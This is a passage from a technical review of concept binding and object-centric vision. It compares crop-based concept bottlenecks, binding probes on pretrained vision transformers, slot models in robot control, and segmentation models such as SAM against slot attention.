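The second model controls for the length of the description. Crops add words, and extra words could help even if they had nothing to do with individual objects. Steinmann and colleagues lowered λ for the full image until its description had about as many words as the object-based system's. Compared with this control, objects from Mask R-CNN raised accuracy on COCOLogic by 8.8 points. The gains on the other datasets ranged from 0.4 points on SUN397 to 2.9 on PASCAL VOC.

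The large gain on COCOLogic partly reflects the choice of detector. Mask R-CNN learned to find COCO's object categories, which also define the COCOLogic classes. The system doesn't receive the detector's category names, but the boxes already pick out the relevant kinds of object. With the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which can segment objects of any kind, the gain over the control was only 2.4 points. The smaller gain is a better estimate for a task whose relevant objects are not known in advance.

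The 68.8 per cent is also the best result from 30 combinations of settings with Mask R-CNN. The lowest was 59.8 per cent, and accuracy depended on the number of crops and how the system combined them. With a single crop, the system reached 67.8 per cent when it added the crop's weights to those of the full image. Most of the benefit on COCOLogic can therefore come from looking more closely at one object, without separating several objects.

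### How combining the objects loses the binding

The crops initially give each object its own description, but most ways of combining them discard the pairing again. Suppose a photograph contains a black dog and a white cat, each crop has a weight of 1 for the words that apply to its object, and the description of the full image is the same whichever animal is black. Adding up the weights of the two crops gives

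black 1, white 1, dog 1, cat 1.

A white dog and a black cat give the same list as a black dog and a white cat. Taking the maximum for each word doesn't help, nor does counting how many crops contain it. This is the same loss as in the example of the red cube and the blue sphere, but here it occurs after the system has separated the objects.

Placing the descriptions one after another keeps the pairing, because "black" and "dog" appear in the same part of the list, but it makes the list longer. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and seven crops, the linear layer has 80,000 inputs instead of 10,000. On COCOLogic, this method reached at most 66.3 per cent, compared with 68.8 per cent for adding the descriptions. COCOLogic's rules don't involve attributes, so keeping the pairing could not make up for the longer list.

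Even with the longer list, a linear layer can't always use the pairing. The system orders the crops by certainty, so the dog may come first in one photograph and second in another. A linear layer adds up a separate contribution for every word in every position, which means that

score(black dog, white cat) + score(white cat, black dog) = score(white dog, black cat) + score(black cat, white dog).

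Both sides contain each of the four words once in the first position and once in the second, so the layer can't give a high score to both scenes with a black dog and a low score to both scenes without one. A set transformer, like the one in the CLEVR-Hans3 experiments, could use the pairing, but a user could no longer read the decision from a list of weights.

### Binding in pretrained models without slots

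Large image networks may already keep track of objects, in which case concept binding might not need slots at all. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* tested this with a probe that receives the vectors x and y of two patches and predicts whether they belong to the same object:

p = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b).

Here σ turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts only the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the number b, while the network stays fixed.

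The product of x and y is essential because a linear probe scores each patch separately and adds the two scores. If patches on object A score u and patches on object B score v, two patches on A get 2u and two on B get 2v. One patch from each gets u + v, which is halfway between the other two totals. The probe therefore can't put both same-object pairs above a threshold and the mixed pair below it.

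The researchers trained the probes on ADE20K, a set of photographs with labelled objects. A probe that always answered "different" would be right for 72.6 per cent of the pairs.

| Network | Best accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 90.2 |
| Classifier trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2 |
| CLIP | 82.9 |
| MAE, trained to fill in hidden patches | 76.3 |

In DINOv2, the probe also did better than one that first assigned each patch to a class such as "car" and then compared the classes, so the network must encode more than the kind of object. In a test image with three red cars and a red boat, the network's middle layers distinguished individual cars, but later layers increasingly grouped the cars together. The middle layers might therefore be better than the final output for separating objects of the same kind.

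MAE's low score is surprising because Seitzer and colleagues found, with DINOSAUR, that MAE features worked reasonably well for training slots. Slot attention may therefore be able to learn to find objects from a network even when this kind of probe can extract little information from it about which patches belong together.

#### Intervening on the binding signal

A probe can detect information that the network never uses. To test whether the binding information matters, the researchers used the trained probe to isolate the part of each patch vector that appeared to carry it, then shuffled those parts among the patches of an image. In DINOv2, this lowered the score for outlining individual objects from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent and the score for labelling regions by category from 44.1 to 39.2 per cent. Replacing the binding part of each patch with the average for its true object raised the object-outlining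 score to 37.0 per cent.

These changes suggest that the information is useful for finding objects. However, the probe may not separate binding information cleanly from other features, so the shuffle could have damaged those too. The researchers say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance. The probe's scores correlated only modestly with the network's attention weights, at about 0.2 in the middle layers.

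#### Distance and objects of the same class

An average accuracy of 90 per cent could hide systematic failures, since two random patches on one object are often close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by an independent researcher, measured how the probe's answers depend on distance. For two patches on the same object at distance d, the average probability of the answer "same" followed

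P(d) = a·e^(−d/L) + c.

The first term shrinks with distance and the second stays constant. On COCO, using DINOv3, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than fifteen patches apart. L was about 5.5 patches, so the first term loses 93 per cent of its value by a distance of fifteen patches. The decline also appeared in CLIP and with two other kinds of probe.

The probe does worst on large objects. On ADE20K, it recognised 97.5 per cent of same-object pairs when the object covered two to four patches, but only 61.6 per cent when it covered 64 or more. A system that relied on this signal could split a bus into several objects and give each its own colour.

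The opposite error is more common between objects of the same class. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at recognising that two patches came from different objects when the objects belonged to the same class. Singal found a similar gap after matching the pairs for distance and size. A simpler test based on how similar the network's representations of the patches were had a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so visual similarity explains only part of the effect. This error is particularly harmful for concept binding because class doesn't distinguish a red mug from a blue mug in the same photograph, so the system depends on keeping their patches apart.

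#### From patches to attributes in vision-language models

Both studies examine which patches belong together, but not whether a model assigns the right attributes to the resulting object. CLIP's patch vectors contain a clear binding signal, yet CLIP can still behave like a bag of words, losing track of which attributes belong to which object. This may be because CLIP compares an image with a caption using a single vector for each. The patches may keep the objects separate while the image's single vector loses the pairing, much as adding up the crops does. Giving CLIP one crop at a time, as Object-Centric Concept Bottlenecks do, reduces the problem because most of the words then describe the same object.

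Vision-language models have similar difficulties, for example when searching for a green T among green Ls and red Ts. Image generators do too. In an example from *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, a dog and a cat both end up wearing sunglasses and a sun hat.

Researchers disagree about how to improve binding. In 2025, Assouel and colleagues proposed adding object-centric binding to models trained like CLIP. The patch probe study suggests that separate object modules may not be necessary, and that better training objectives could strengthen the binding that transformers already learn.

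The clearest interventions on attribute binding come from language models. Feng and Steinhardt reported in 2023 that language models link a person to an attribute, such as Alice to "lives in Shanghai", by adding the same kind of code to both. Editing the codes can make the model link the attribute to someone else. The corresponding test for images would swap the codes of a red mug and a blue mug and check whether the model's answers about their colours also swap. Shuffling the codes among patches is a weaker test because it shows only that performance gets worse.

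### Slots compared with dense features

Even if a pretrained network contains the necessary information, slots could make it easier to use. Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026), in *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a red cube and carry it to a target. The robot learned from 1,000 demonstrations and was tested on cube and target positions that had not occurred in training.

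All versions used DINO features and the same kind of control network, but they differed in how they passed the image to it.

| Representation | Vectors for two cameras | Success, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| One summary per image | 2 | 32.6 |
| Grid of 4 by 4 patches | 32 | 31.7 |
| Slots | 14 | 55.0 |
| Grid of 14 by 14 patches | 392 | 1.0 |

The slots beat the summary by 22.4 points, and the small grid did no better than the summary despite having 16 times as many vectors. The large grid's result is not comparable because the grid needed so much memory that the robot could use only one frame at a time and plan only one step. Li and colleagues don't treat that result as evidence against dense features.

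The comparison doesn't fully show how much of the gain comes from dividing the image into objects. The slot model, SPOT, had extra training on COCO, while the alternatives used DINO's features directly. The small grid also kept only 16 of the 196 patches from each camera, so it may have missed details of the cube. A fairer test would give the control network all the patches and several frames, or train another kind of compression on the same COCO images.

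The task also involves only one cube, so it tests whether slots help locate an object, not whether they keep the attributes of several objects separate. Stacking a red cube on a green one tests this second ability more directly, but the slot-based robot succeeded in only 5.3 per cent of attempts. In 72 per cent, it never grasped the cube. Li and colleagues attribute this to the arm hiding the cube from one of the cameras, since the slots have no memory of objects out of sight.

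Questions about pictures test combinations of attributes more directly. Steinmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kapl and colleagues in which object-centric models answered questions about new combinations better than baselines built on large pretrained models. According to the study's title, they did so "with less compute". Together with the robot results, this suggests that adding slots on top of pretrained features can be useful, even when those features already contain information about objects.

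### Are segmentation models enough?

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues argue that slots are no longer the best way to separate objects. A segmentation model can outline each object, and an ordinary image network can then encode the objects one at a time. This method handles any number of objects, whereas slot models are sensitive to that number, according to *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2024).

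They compared slot models with SAM and with HQES, a segmentation model trained on 151,000 images. Besides the foreground ARI, they measured how well the predicted masks overlap the true ones. For each true mask, they found the best predicted mask and divided the area the two share by the area they cover together. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MOVi-C, ARI | MOVi-C, overlap | MOVi-E, ARI | MOVi-E, overlap |
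|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| DINOSAUR, fine-tuned | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The segmentation models scored highest on every measure, without training on either dataset. The difference in overlap is partly due to resolution, because DINOSAUR assigns whole patches to slots and enlarges the resulting masks, so its outlines are coarse even when it has found the right object. Resolution affects the foreground ARI less, but the segmentation models still led on that measure by 6 points on MOVi-C and by 14 to 16 on MOVi-E, which has more objects per scene.

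Rubinstein and colleagues then used the masks to classify photographs with misleading backgrounds. Their system, OCCAM, isolates each object, for example by placing it on a grey background, and classifies it separately. On one difficult set, accuracy was 78.5 per cent with masks from HQES and 71.5 per cent with masks from the fine-tuned DINOSAUR. On another set, accuracy with masks reached 100 per cent.

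OCCAM must still select the mask that contains the labeled object. One of its two selection methods picks the mask for which the classifier gives the true label the highest probability. This measures how well the system could work with perfect selection, but nobody could use it on a new photograph, where the true label is unknown. It can also inflate the results, because with many masks, one is more likely to produce the right label by chance. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that selecting the right object remains a challenge.

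Slots retain one advantage in that they can learn to separate objects without outlines drawn by people. This matters most for microscope images and other material that differs from the training data of existing segmentation models. For photographs, the advantage is smaller than it seems. According to *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026), models that learn both the division and the representation from scratch fail to find objects in natural images, and the successful ones depend on encoders pretrained on millions of images. The paper's own method is designed mainly to learn good object representations, using supplied masks that it needs only during training.

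A segmentation model could replace slot attention in concept binding, but not the steps that follow. A mask separates a red mug from a blue one, but the pixels inside it still combine the mug's colour, shape and texture. The system would need an encoder that divides each masked object into attribute blocks. It could then cluster those blocks and build a retrieval corpus, as the Neural Concept Binder does. A suitable first test would use photographs of the same kinds of object in different colours, with labels that depend on which object has which colour. COCOLogic can't test this because its labels stay the same when two objects swap colours.
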